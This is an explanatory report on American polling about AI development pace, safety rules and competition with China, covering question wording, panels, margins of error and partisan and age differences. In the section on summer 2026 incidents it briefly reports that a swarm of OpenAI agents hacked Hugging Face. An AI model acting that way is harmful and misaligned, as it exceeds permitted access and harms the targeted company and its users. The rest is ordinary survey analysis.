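# Public opinion in the United States and China on racing for AI versus AI safety

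## What the surveys ask and how to read them

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and American officials often defend the pace of development by pointing to China. In September 2026 the heads of three American AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, asked the industry to slow down. Two days later President Donald Trump answered that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump sees AI as a contest with China and wants little regulation so that the United States stays ahead, and that he and his allies dismiss the executives' warnings as overblown or self-serving.

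Three years earlier, AI companies were making this argument. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, from 2023, describes Altman telling Americans to cheer OpenAI on rather than "authoritarian governments", and Microsoft's Brad Smith warning that China might race ahead. Vox countered with a poll in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In 2024, TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* used another poll in the same way. But advocates of speed can also cite polls. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a Politico poll in which many Americans, especially Trump's voters, prioritised keeping a lead over other countries.

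There are three competing views of public opinion, and each could be true of one country and false of the other. In all three, racing means developing AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of a rival country and accepting less safety work as a result.

On the caution view, most people want AI developed carefully and would accept a slower pace, while governments and companies drive the race without a public mandate.

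According to the leadership view, most people want their own country to be ahead of its rivals in AI, so a government that races is doing what its people want.

On the cue-following view, most people have no firm opinion about AI policy and answer surveys with whatever comes to mind. They take their positions from leaders they trust, and their answers change when those leaders change position.

### Leadership questions and trade-off questions

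A leadership question asks how important it is to lead in AI and mentions no downside. An invented example is "How important is it to you that our country has the most advanced AI in the world?" A trade-off question includes a downside. Another invented example is "Should our government require safety tests for new AI systems, even if another country gets ahead as a result?" Respondents can support leadership without weighing it against anything else, just as they can support better hospitals when the question doesn't mention taxes. The trade-off question is closer to the choice a government faces, though the answers still depend on how serious respondents imagine the downside to be.

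Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) includes a typical leadership question, which asks how important, "if at all", it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Respondents choose among five answers, from "extremely" to "not at all" important. Pew's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% chose one of the top two answers. Another 34% chose "somewhat important", so a writer could also accurately report that 77% consider it at least somewhat important.

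A 2025 Gallup survey asked both kinds of question. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, 9% wanted the fastest possible development even with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If the same people answered both questions, at least 59% must have given both answers (80 plus 79, less 100). Quoting only the 79% as support for racing, or only the 80% as indifference to China, therefore leaves out what most of those people also said.

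Trade-off questions differ in what respondents must give up. Gallup's respondents had to accept slower development, but a person may accept that while believing the country will keep its lead. In the Politico poll that Goddard summarises, the downside was potentially falling behind, and the public split. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach, to manage potential risks, and rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose the careful approach. Fox described each option only by its benefit, so voters had to work out for themselves what they would give up by choosing it.

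### "Slow down", "pause", "stop" and "regulate"

Slowing, pausing, stopping and regulating AI are separate proposals, though people who quote polls tend to treat them as degrees of the same wish. Slowing means development continues at a lower speed, with no set date or particular method. A pause halts some of the work until a deadline passes or developers meet a condition. Stopping has no planned restart, and its advocates often mean only one kind of AI, such as systems far more capable than humans. Regulation sets rules for what companies must do, such as testing, audits and disclosure, and may not change the pace of development.

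Support for one policy therefore does not count as support for another. Someone can want independent audits but oppose any delay, or favour a ban on superhuman systems but want medical AI sooner. A slowdown can be unilateral, where one country slows whatever others do, or reciprocal, where it slows only if its rivals do too. If a question does not specify which, the percentage in favour includes supporters of both.

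Americans seem to distinguish between the proposals when pollsters let them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll of 2,051 adults, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely and most preferred to slow it down, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that in the Politico poll, 48% favoured a pause to reduce the risks, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% did not know. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, but that figure does not measure support for a pause.

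News reports make the survey wording even less clear. Goddard describes the public in the Politico poll as "split" over slowing down and perhaps falling behind, while the Blaze reports that a plurality supports a pause. Readers cannot tell from these two accounts whether Politico asked one question or two.

"Too fast" is a judgment about pace, and a person who makes it may want a new law, a boycott or nothing at all. IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) cites figures on pace and human control, but cautions that they do not establish which regulations the respondents would back. Gallup also did not ask which rules people wanted to keep.

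### Who answers

Pollsters can recruit a sample of a whole population in two ways. One is a probability panel, a standing group of respondents recruited at random from that population. The AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press news agency and the research organisation NORC, uses such a panel, which its *Survey Methodology* (2026) describes. NORC draws households at random from a list that covers about 97% of American households, then approaches them by mail, email, telephone and in person. For the July 2026 survey, about 25% of the households it approached had joined the panel, and about 30% of the members it invited completed the questionnaire. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall response rate of 7.4%.

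An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up themselves, usually online. The Harris Poll (2025) recruits from various commercial opt-in panels, and YouGov (2026) also uses opt-in recruitment for its polls with the *Economist*. Opt-in surveys are cheap and quick, but nobody knows how likely a given adult was to end up in the sample. People who volunteer for web surveys may also feel differently about technology than other adults do, which matters for questions about AI.

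Both kinds of pollster then weight their results. Suppose graduates make up half of the respondents but a third of adults. The pollster counts each graduate as two thirds of a person and each non-graduate as one and a third, which restores the right proportions. AP-NORC weights by age, gender, region, race, education and 2024 vote, and Harris adds income, marital status, party, ideology and other traits. Weighting corrects only for the traits it includes, so if graduates who answer are keener on AI than graduates who don't, the results will still be biased. This can also happen in a probability panel with a 7.4% response rate, so its advantage over an opt-in panel is real but smaller than the word "random" suggests.

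It is hard to tell from published results how much the choice of panel affects answers about AI. In a May 2026 *Economist*/YouGov poll, 71% of Americans said AI development was too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In two probability panels, the figure was 63% in February and 64% in September. The gap could come from the panels, the dates or the wording.

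Pollsters also define the public differently. Pew interviews adults, Fox interviews registered voters, and the AI Policy Institute interviews likely voters, who are probably older and more interested in politics than adults overall. Fox drew 1,001 names at random from a national voter file, rather than from a panel, and reached them by phone or text.

Surveys also differ in how they treat people with no opinion. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives the February answers as 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly and 16% not sure. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives AP-NORC's September answers as 64% too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, which leaves almost nobody unsure. If the difference comes from the answer options and not from the seven months between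 the polls, then unsure people who have to choose mostly pick "about right" or "too slow". Dropping Pew's unsure respondents from the base would also raise its 63% to 75%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) keeps unsure respondents in its base and says so.

Sponsors choose the questions and decide which answers to publicise, which is a reason to read the exact wording but only a weak reason to discard the result. The 2023 and 2024 polls that Vox and TIME quoted both came from the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that, in TIME's words, advocates "a more cautious path". In its 2024 poll, respondents chose between a "careful controlled approach", illustrated by keeping dangerous tools from terrorists, and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The mention of terrorists surely helped the careful option, which 75% in each party chose. Even so, Fox,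 which has no comparable campaign to promote, found about the same share a year and a half later with milder wording. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, has the opposite interest because it works on American technological competitiveness, yet Gallup still reported 80% for keeping the rules.

### The margin of error

Even a perfect random sample differs from the population by luck. If a share p of n randomly chosen people gives a certain answer, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

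1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the sample's share and the true share. About 95% of samples give a share within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. Since p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, pollsters use that value and publish a single margin for the whole survey.

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults in September 2026. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.25/2,140), or about 2.1 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports a margin of 2.9 points for this poll. The difference comes from the design effect, the factor by which weighting and the sampling method increase the variance. Because the margin grows with the square root of the variance, the design effect is (2.9/2.1)², or about 1.9. The 2,140 interviews are therefore as informative as roughly 1,140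 from a simple random sample.

Not every pollster makes this adjustment for weighting. Annenberg reports a design effect of 1.67, which gives a margin of 3.48 points for 1,320 people. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports 4.2 points for 1,007 likely voters, which implies a design effect of about 1.85. But Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for a nonprofit that campaigns against unchecked AI development, reports 2.2 points for 2,000 people. That is the margin for an unweighted random sample, so the true margin is wider. For opt-in panels, any margin of error also depends on the assumption that the volunteers, once weighted, behave like a random sample.

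Subgroups have larger margins of error than the full sample. In AP-NORC's July survey, the margin was 3.7 points overall, 5.4 for Democrats and 6.0 for Republicans. The margin for the difference between the parties is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, about 8 points, so a 5-point party difference in a poll of that size could easily be due to chance.

The margin of error reflects sampling error alone, which AP-NORC calls "only one of many potential sources of error". It does not account for people who refuse to take part, misreport their views or misread the question. Most importantly, it does not account for question wording. Fox News warns in its method note that the wording and order of questions can influence results. Gallup found 80% support for safety rules and Politico found 48% support for a pause, and margins of two or three points cannot explain that 32-point gap.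 Researchers can measure the effect of wording by giving random halves of a sample different versions of a question.

### From answers to policy

Salience is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues, especially when voting. The percentage of people who favour a policy does not measure salience. A voter can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then vote based on the price of groceries. A large majority that hardly cares about an issue may have less influence on a politician than a small minority that votes on that issue alone. People may also care about something narrower than AI as a whole. Data centres became an issue in several 2026 midterm campaigns, but a voter angry about a nearby data centre may have no view on China.

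An elite cue is a signal from a politician, party or other leader that people use to form their own opinion. Pew's question about AI leadership illustrates why the effect of cues is hard to identify. In that survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, and Trump has said that the country "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". His supporters may have adopted his view, or they may already have cared more about national strength and chosen him partly for that reason. A single survey cannot distinguish these explanations. A researcher would have to compare opinion before and after a leader changes position, or show a cue to a random half of the respondents.

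Policy responsiveness is the degree to which government decisions follow changes in public opinion. It differs from agreement between policy and opinion at one moment. UDN's *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展* ("67% of Americans disapprove of Trump leaving AI unchecked"), a Taiwanese report on a *Washington Post* poll of October 2026, describes a disagreement at one moment. Two thirds of the public rejected Trump's refusal to regulate AI, and the White House replied that it was working to keep the United States in the lead with appropriate safeguards. Measuring responsiveness requires checking whether policy changes after opinion does, and by how much. UDN also reports that many Republican candidates had begun to distance themselves from the White House on AI, which is one way policy could start to change.

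Almost every number above is American, because far more usable polling exists for the United States than for China. In September 2026 alone, AP-NORC, CBS News and Politico each asked Americans about the pace of AI, so readers can compare their results. Few Chinese surveys can be checked against each other this way, so an error in one can distort the overall picture more than an error in one American survey would. Some respondents in China may also hide views that seem risky to hold.

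## The case that Americans put safety ahead of speed

Enough polls have asked Americans about AI that the case for their preferring caution does not depend on any one of them. The main evidence comes from questions that mention the downsides of caution. Since 2024, pollsters have told Americans that caution could mean slower development, less competitive companies or a Chinese lead, and most respondents have still chosen caution. This suggests that people don't favour safety only because they overlook its downsides. In most of the polls that report results by party, a majority of Republicans also chose caution, although a Republican president argues the opposite.

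### When the price is slower development

In the 2025 question that produced the 80% to 9% result, Gallup told respondents that maintaining the rules could mean slower development and that the fastest development could mean fewer rules. Mentioning only one of these drawbacks would have pushed people towards the other answer. Vigers and Lall report that 88% of Democrats, 79% of Republicans and 79% of independents wanted to keep the rules. Even if the 11% who were unsure had all chosen speed, the result would have been 80% to 20%.

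The 80% who want to keep the rules include most of the Americans who trust AI. Gallup also asked respondents whether they trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, and 31% did so fully or somewhat. Trust was more common among people who wanted the fastest development (56%) than among people who wanted to keep the rules (30%). But the second group is so large that its 30% amounts to 24% of all adults, or roughly three in four of those who trust AI.

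Two details of Gallup's wording probably increased support for the rules. "Maintain" implies that the rules already exist, and people tend to prefer keeping rules to introducing them. But TIME noted in 2024 that the United States had no comprehensive AI regulation. Gallup also asked about AI safety and data security together, so the 80% would include someone who worries only about leaked medical records and has no opinion about racing China.

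Quinnipiac's September 2026 question has neither problem. It was about a new requirement that AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 86% supported it while 9% opposed it. Respondents could only support or oppose the requirement, and people tend to agree with proposals in that format. This may have added a few points to the support, but it can't have produced a 77-point gap.

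Quinnipiac also asked what American AI companies should do and offered four answers. It found that 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. El Balad, an Arabic-language news site, reports that 14% wanted the current pace and 5% wanted to go faster. The "stop" answer describes a temporary pause, which explains how 30% could choose it in the same month that CBS News found very few people who wanted to stop AI completely.

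The 77% who chose to stop or slow down were answering on a slightly lopsided scale, with two options below the current pace and one above it. A person looking for a moderate answer would probably choose "slow down". The question also mentioned no downside to the cautious answers. Still, 5% chose to go faster, the answer closest to racing as defined here, and a more balanced scale would have to increase that share many times over to reach a majority.

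The 2025 Axios Harris 100 poll is weaker evidence. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower, while 23% preferred rapid advancement despite errors. It is hard to oppose "getting it right," so the 23% is, if anything, surprisingly high.

### When the price is losing ground to China

People may see slower development as a minor drawback, particularly if they expect the United States to stay ahead anyway. Losing the American lead is a more serious one, and opponents of regulation often argue that regulation risks it. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*, names Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks among those who have made this argument.

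Swartz's employer, the polling firm Change Research, put their argument to registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China. Among Republicans, more people wanted stricter rules than opposed them, but supporters fell short of a majority. In March 2025, the firm had asked 2,299 registered voters a similar question, about rules that would make American companies less competitive globally. Majorities in every party group chose the rules.

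Swartz calls this a consistent pattern, which is true of voters as a whole, but Republican support looks weaker in the later survey. The mention of China may have reduced Republican support for the rules, or Republicans may have moved towards Trump's position in the year between the surveys. Change Research altered both the wording and the date, so its results fit either explanation.

Fox News found a larger majority in December 2025, when 8 in 10 voters chose a careful approach to AI over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that majorities of every group did so, though men, Republicans, conservatives and voters over 65 were more likely than others to favor speed. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran the survey together, so a deliberate tilt in the wording is unlikely.

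An early version of this result comes from the AI Policy Institute's June 2024 poll, in which 75% in each party chose the careful approach. Another question in that poll is more informative. TIME reports that half of the voters wanted the United States to use its lead to impose safety restrictions and strict tests, so that no country could build a powerful AI system, while only 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage.

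The cautious answer to that question assumes that America is ahead and will use its lead to hold everyone back, so a voter who wants American dominance could comfortably choose it. The 50% result is good evidence that voters do not want to race, but poor evidence that they would accept second place. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a newer result, 78% to 8% for mandatory standards over no regulation, which is also poor evidence that voters would accept second place.

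All of these questions are vague about what the United States would give up by choosing safety. Change Research asked voters to consider "potentially" losing the lead, without saying how likely that was or what China would do with it. People who think the American lead is secure can choose rules without expecting to give anything up, though few people seem to think so. In Gallup's 2025 survey, only 12% said the United States was moving ahead of other countries in AI, while 22% said it was falling behind and 34% said it was keeping pace.

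By contrast, only 48% favoured a pause in Politico's 2026 poll. This suggests that Americans are more willing to risk some of their lead for rules than for a halt. The comparison is rough because the polls also differ in sample and date. But Quinnipiac asked the same respondents about both kinds of policy in the same week, and 86% supported standards while 30% supported a conditional stop.

### Safety against innovation

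Some pollsters ask which goal should come first without saying what people would give up by choosing it. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, covers a Fox News poll from May 2026 in which 80% of voters said that AI regulation should prioritise protecting the public interest and 19% said promoting innovation. Democrats (83%), independents (82%) and Republicans (77%) barely differed, and in a poll of 1,002 voters, chance alone can produce a six-point gap between parties.

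"The public interest" is an easy phrase to support, and the question presupposes that there will be regulation. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a mid-September 2026 survey of likely voters that used plainer words. When it came to AI, 76% prioritised safety, 12% prioritised innovation and 11% were unsure. These respondents answered online, whereas about three quarters of Fox's spoke to a live interviewer. People sometimes give an interviewer the answer that sounds more responsible, but the online respondents favoured safety by about as much.

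In the same September survey, pollsters also asked which goal Trump prioritises, and 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% did not know. Yet 73% of Republicans chose safety as their own priority. Because 73% and 42% add up to 115%, at least 15% of Republicans must have chosen safety while believing that Trump puts innovation first, and the real overlap is probably larger. These people are not copying the position they attribute to Trump, which is evidence against the cue-following view. It is less clear whether the other Republicans are following him, because many either think he already agrees with them or don't know where he stands. A clearer signal from him could still change their views.

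In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81% put safety first, but news reports differ on what the alternative was. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg article, describes it as the pursuit of innovation. El Balad describes it as staying at the front of the innovation race. If El Balad's description is right, the 81% would be stronger evidence about racing, because respondents chose safety over a lead against competitors.

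Claims Journal adds that it is unclear how Quinnipiac's respondents would rank safety against competition with China, since 69% also agreed that staying ahead of China is important. AP-NORC's September poll gives a partial answer because its respondents rated several goals for government policy on the same scale. The Los Angeles Times reports that about 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. About half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. Republicans rated competition higher than Democrats did, while the parties gave similar ratings to human control. Respondents did not have to choose between these goals, but their ratings put human control well ahead of competition with China.

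The table lists the polls in which respondents chose between caution and speed, or between safety and innovation. A dash means that the cited source does not give results by party.

| Sponsor and source | Date and sample | Choice offered | Result | Cautious answer by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, in TIME | June 2024, 1,040 people | Careful, controlled approach, or as fast as possible to be first | 75% careful in both main parties | Democrats 75%, Republicans 75% |
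| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, in Vigers and Lall | 2025, US adults | Keep safety rules even if slower, or fastest development even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% | Democrats 88%, independents 79%, Republicans 79% |
| Axios and Harris, in The Daily Beast | 2025, US public | Get AI right even if slower, or move fast despite errors | 77% to 23% | — |
| Fox News, in Balara | 12–15 December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 to 2 in 10 | Majorities in both parties, larger among Democrats |
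| Change Research, in Swartz | 3–7 April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules even if China may take the lead, or no stricter rules | Majority for stricter rules | More Republicans for than against |
| Fox News, in Balara | 15–18 May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Regulation should first protect the public interest, or promote innovation | 80% to 19% | Democrats 83%, independents 82%, Republicans 77% |
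| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Prioritise safety, or innovation | 76% to 12% | Democrats 80%, independents 77%, Republicans 73% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 adults | Support or oppose independent safety standards, even if slower | 86% to 9% | — |

Views differ less consistently by age than by party. In Fox's December poll, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to want a careful approach, but in its May poll, 88% of voters over 65 put the public interest first, compared with 66% of those under 30. The Axios Harris poll also found older people more cautious, with 91% of baby boomers wanting companies to take their time, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials.

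The mention of China in December may have drawn older voters towards speed, but AP-NORC named no rival when it asked about pace and also found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. Perhaps younger people are more uneasy about AI but less convinced that regulation is the remedy. Fox's May results fit that idea, with 69% of voters under 30 calling AI regulation urgent, against 84% of those over 65. The Axios Harris result does not fit it well. All three choice questions produced a majority for caution in every age group, so the disagreement is about the size of that majority.

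### What people mean by safety

People in a majority that favors "safety" can have quite different fears. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm.

In AP-NORC's poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a respondent who drives a truck in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing work like his to self-driving trucks that run day and night. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

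This makes it hard to turn these polls into a policy. Safety tests for the most powerful models might reassure a person who worries about rogue agents but would do little for Theusch, so a government could pass a strict testing law and still leave much of the cautious majority dissatisfied. A slower pace would offer something to both, which may be one reason "slow down" does well when pollsters include it among several answers.

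Americans can favor caution and still fear losing to China, but some respondents reject the logic of the race. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who also took part in the AP-NORC poll, said she didn't understand why Americans should have to do something just because China is doing it. Pollsters rarely ask people why they chose the cautious answer, so the number who share her reasoning is unknown.

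### Views of the current pace

Questions about whether AI is moving too fast leave out what would be lost by slowing down, so they are a weaker test of whether Americans put safety ahead of speed. Labow reports that in AP-NORC's September poll, 64% of respondents said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

The Republican majority is narrow. In AP-NORC's July survey, the margin of error for Republicans was about 1.6 times the overall margin. If that ratio held in September, when the overall margin was 2.9 points, the Republican margin was about 4.7 points, and the true share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too fast could have been as low as 49%.

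An *Economist*/YouGov poll of 25–27 July 2026 had similar results but a smaller party gap, with 68% of Democrats, 65% of independents and 56% of Republicans thinking AI was advancing too quickly. A CBS News/YouGov poll in September found that views of AI did not closely follow party. AP-NORC's 22-point gap is hard to reconcile with that finding. Democrats may have answered AP-NORC's question based on their opinion of the president's policies. In *Trump and AI*, 86% of Democrats disapproved of his handling of AI.

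Republicans agree more about safety rules than about speed. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 79% of them wanted to keep safety rules even if AI development slowed, while 54% in AP-NORC's 2026 poll thought the pace was too fast. The surveys are a year apart and worded differently, but a gap that large implies that many Republicans who are content with the current pace still want rules, so advocates of racing can't count everyone who calls the pace "about right" as an ally.

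### Whether the incidents of summer 2026 changed opinion

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Claims Journal places the hack among a spate of security breaches that have increased pressure on Trump's hands-off approach. Americans may have become more cautious afterwards, but the figures above make this hard to judge. Many date from September, and most of those have no earlier result for comparison. Quinnipiac gave no earlier result for the question on which 86% supported independent standards, and Fox News asked different questions in December and May, both before the hack.

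The best comparison comes from a question that Quinnipiac asked in both March and September. The share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and 53% in September. The two-point fall is well within the margin of error, so the breaches had no visible effect on answers to this question.

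Quinnipiac repeated one other question, and opinion on it did change. In March, 65% of respondents said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and in September 72% did. The September margin of error was 3.5 points. If the March margin was similar, the margin for the difference is about 5 points, so the seven-point rise is probably real. However, it may have little to do with the hack. Claims Journal attributes the backlash to rising electricity prices.

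The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison of views on AI's pace comes from two pollsters. Pew Research Center in February and an *Economist*/YouGov poll in late July, using nearly identical answer options, both found that 63% of respondents chose "too quickly." The share who called the pace about right was 19% in Pew's survey and 24% in YouGov's, and YouGov's unsure share was correspondingly smaller. These differences could easily reflect the two panels. Tech Newsday reported a "too quickly" share of 71% in a May *Economist*/YouGov poll, but this would show that concern fell over the summer only if the wording was the same in both months, and Tech Newsday paraphrases the May wording.

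Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) cannot settle the matter either. Gallup interviewed 3,152 adults for it in June, before the hack. The published highlights cover AI use, trust and training, but give no new figure for the choice between safety rules and speed. They do show that trust in AI stayed low and barely changed over the year, while optimism about its effects on jobs, productivity and the economy declined.

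Worry was growing before the breaches. Bloomberg Law describes the 55% in Quinnipiac's March poll as an 11% increase since April 2025, probably meaning 11 percentage points. The March poll also found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. In Fox's December 2025 poll, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. The rise was 13 points among voters under 30 and 11 among independents.

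Support for slowing down was already 72% in the 2023 poll that Vox described, so an alarming incident can add few new supporters. It might make AI matter more to people who already favor caution, but these questions do not measure that. Even a clear jump in September would have been hard to interpret, because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had by then asked for a slowdown, and respondents could have been reacting to them.

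## The case that Americans want to stay ahead of China

Many Americans who want AI developed carefully also want their country to lead in it. Pollsters with quite different sponsors and methods have found that majorities favor American leadership, and some of these majorities are about as large as those for safety rules. Supporters of rapid development can fairly say that the government and the public share this goal.

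In the strongest version of their argument, leadership is the goal and caution is a way of pursuing it. If Chinese companies made the most powerful systems, American safety rules would not cover them, because those rules bind American companies. On this view, a president who refuses to slow down may be less careful than voters would like, but he is pursuing a goal they share and protecting the lead that makes their safety rules worth having.

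### How many people want to lead

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) makes the strongest claim of public support for staying ahead in AI. RAND, an American nonprofit research institution, surveyed 2,000 adults from its American Life Panel in spring 2025 to find out whether they shared the Trump administration's view that AI is a contest the country must win. It concluded that the answer was "a resounding yes".

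When RAND asked respondents to rate the importance of American world leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), 37% chose 10 and 72% chose 6 or higher. RAND also asked how concerned they would be if China became the world leader, and the answers were almost identical, with 38% choosing 10 and 72% choosing 6 or higher.

The average rating for American leadership was about 7.3 on a scale of 0 to 10. But 13% chose the midpoint and 15% chose something lower, including 6% who chose 0. Only 7% chose 9, so people who felt strongly in favor mostly chose 10. Some of them may have meant "critical to the national interest", and others may have just meant "yes, definitely".

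In June 2026, 22% of Pew's 3,488 respondents chose its top answer, "extremely important", compared with the 37% who chose ten out of ten in RAND's survey. Another 21% told Pew it was very important, 13% said not too important and 9% not at all. The lower figure doesn't mean that support fell, because the surveys used different answer scales and RAND also asked about leading in the use of AI.

AP-NORC's figure for competing with China, slightly under half, is close to Pew's 43%. Both come from probability panels, so a little over four in ten Americans probably feel strongly about competing with China.

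Gallup found 79% support for having more advanced AI than other countries, close to Pew's 77%, which also includes mild supporters. Vigers and Lall also report that 85% of Gallup's respondents thought a global competition for the most advanced AI was already under way.

Quinnipiac's 69% is less certain evidence, because news reports describe the question differently. Claims Journal says it was about staying ahead of China, while El Balad says respondents thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China in AI development. El Balad's version would be easier to agree with, since a country can compete without leading, so it would be weaker evidence that Americans want to stay ahead.

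TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) reports that 69% of 1,978 registered voters would be concerned if adversaries like China were winning the AI race. TechNet is a technology industry group whose members benefit from that finding, and the words "adversaries" and "winning" invite concern. But RAND, which has no such interest, found about as much concern with plainer wording.

RAND says the public appears to agree that winning the race should be a top national priority, but its respondents rated leadership on its own, not against other goals. In AP-NORC's poll, competing with China ranked below human control and, the Los Angeles Times reports, below growing the economy and limiting environmental harm. The wish to lead is widespread among Americans, but most of them have higher priorities.

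### Who cares most about leading

Groups differ much more on whether they want the US to lead than on whether they want safety rules. The table shows Pew's results from June 2026, with people who lean towards a party counted as part of it.

| Group | Extremely or very important | Somewhat important | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 34% | 22% |
| Republicans | 54% | 32% | 14% |
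| Democrats | 34% | 35% | 29% |
| Men | 50% | 31% | 18% |
| Women | 36% | 36% | 25% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 50% | 31% | 18% |
| Some college or less | 39% | 35% | 24% |
| Aged 18–29 | 26% | 37% | 36% |
| Aged 30–49 | 37% | 35% | 25% |
| Aged 50–64 | 51% | 33% | 16% |
| Aged 65 and over | 56% | 30% | 11% |

The gap between the youngest and oldest adults is 30 points, compared with 20 points between the parties. Adults under 30 are the only group in which more people dismiss American leadership than care strongly about it. RAND found the same pattern by sex, education and age a year earlier, so it probably isn't specific to one panel or news cycle.

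Neither party's voters reject the goal of US leadership in AI. Democrats are less keen than Republicans, but 69% of them still call it at least somewhat important. Pew Research Center notes that Joe Biden, a president of their own party, also emphasised keeping AI away from adversaries like China, who might use it for cyberattacks or to strengthen their armed forces.

### Opportunity or fear

People might want the United States to lead because they expect AI to bring great benefits, or because they fear what China would do with it. RAND tried to separate these motives by asking respondents how well they knew AI applications such as ChatGPT, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and self-driving cars. Among people of the same sex, education and generation, those who said they knew these applications better rated American leadership as more important, but were about as worried about Chinese leadership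 as everyone else.

RAND concludes from this that many Americans want to lead mainly to seize the opportunities of a promising technology, and that worry about China comes from a general sense of rivalry rather than fears about AI in particular.

The first conclusion is plausible. Gallup found that 46% of people who use AI trust it to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 31% of all adults, and people who trust a technology have more reason to want their country to excel at it. But RAND asked people to rate their own familiarity with AI, and it did not control for party or interest in politics. Someone who follows the news closely will hear a lot about both AI and the race. Caring about national strength could also lead people to learn about AI.

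Readers also can't tell how different RAND's two trends are. Its chart shows concern about China rising slightly with familiarity too, and RAND publishes neither the slopes nor their margins of error. Crowding at the top of the scale can't explain the difference, though, because almost equal numbers of respondents chose 10 on both questions.

The second conclusion is weaker. The flat line that RAND found could still reflect worry about AI if nearly everyone has that worry, however familiar they are with AI. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten adults in a Gallup survey thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. People can fear such an attack without ever having used a chatbot.

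Surveys suggest that fear motivates this support at least as much as opportunity does. In the same Gallup survey, only 43% thought AI would help the economy and 37% thought it would help national security. In April 2026, Fox News asked voters whether AI helps or hurts various parts of life. Competitiveness with other countries was the only area where more people said it helps (38%) than hurts (32%). On jobs, 56% said it hurts and 21% said it helps. Many voters therefore seem to want their country to lead in a technology they expect to do damage at home, probably more out of self-defence than enthusiasm.

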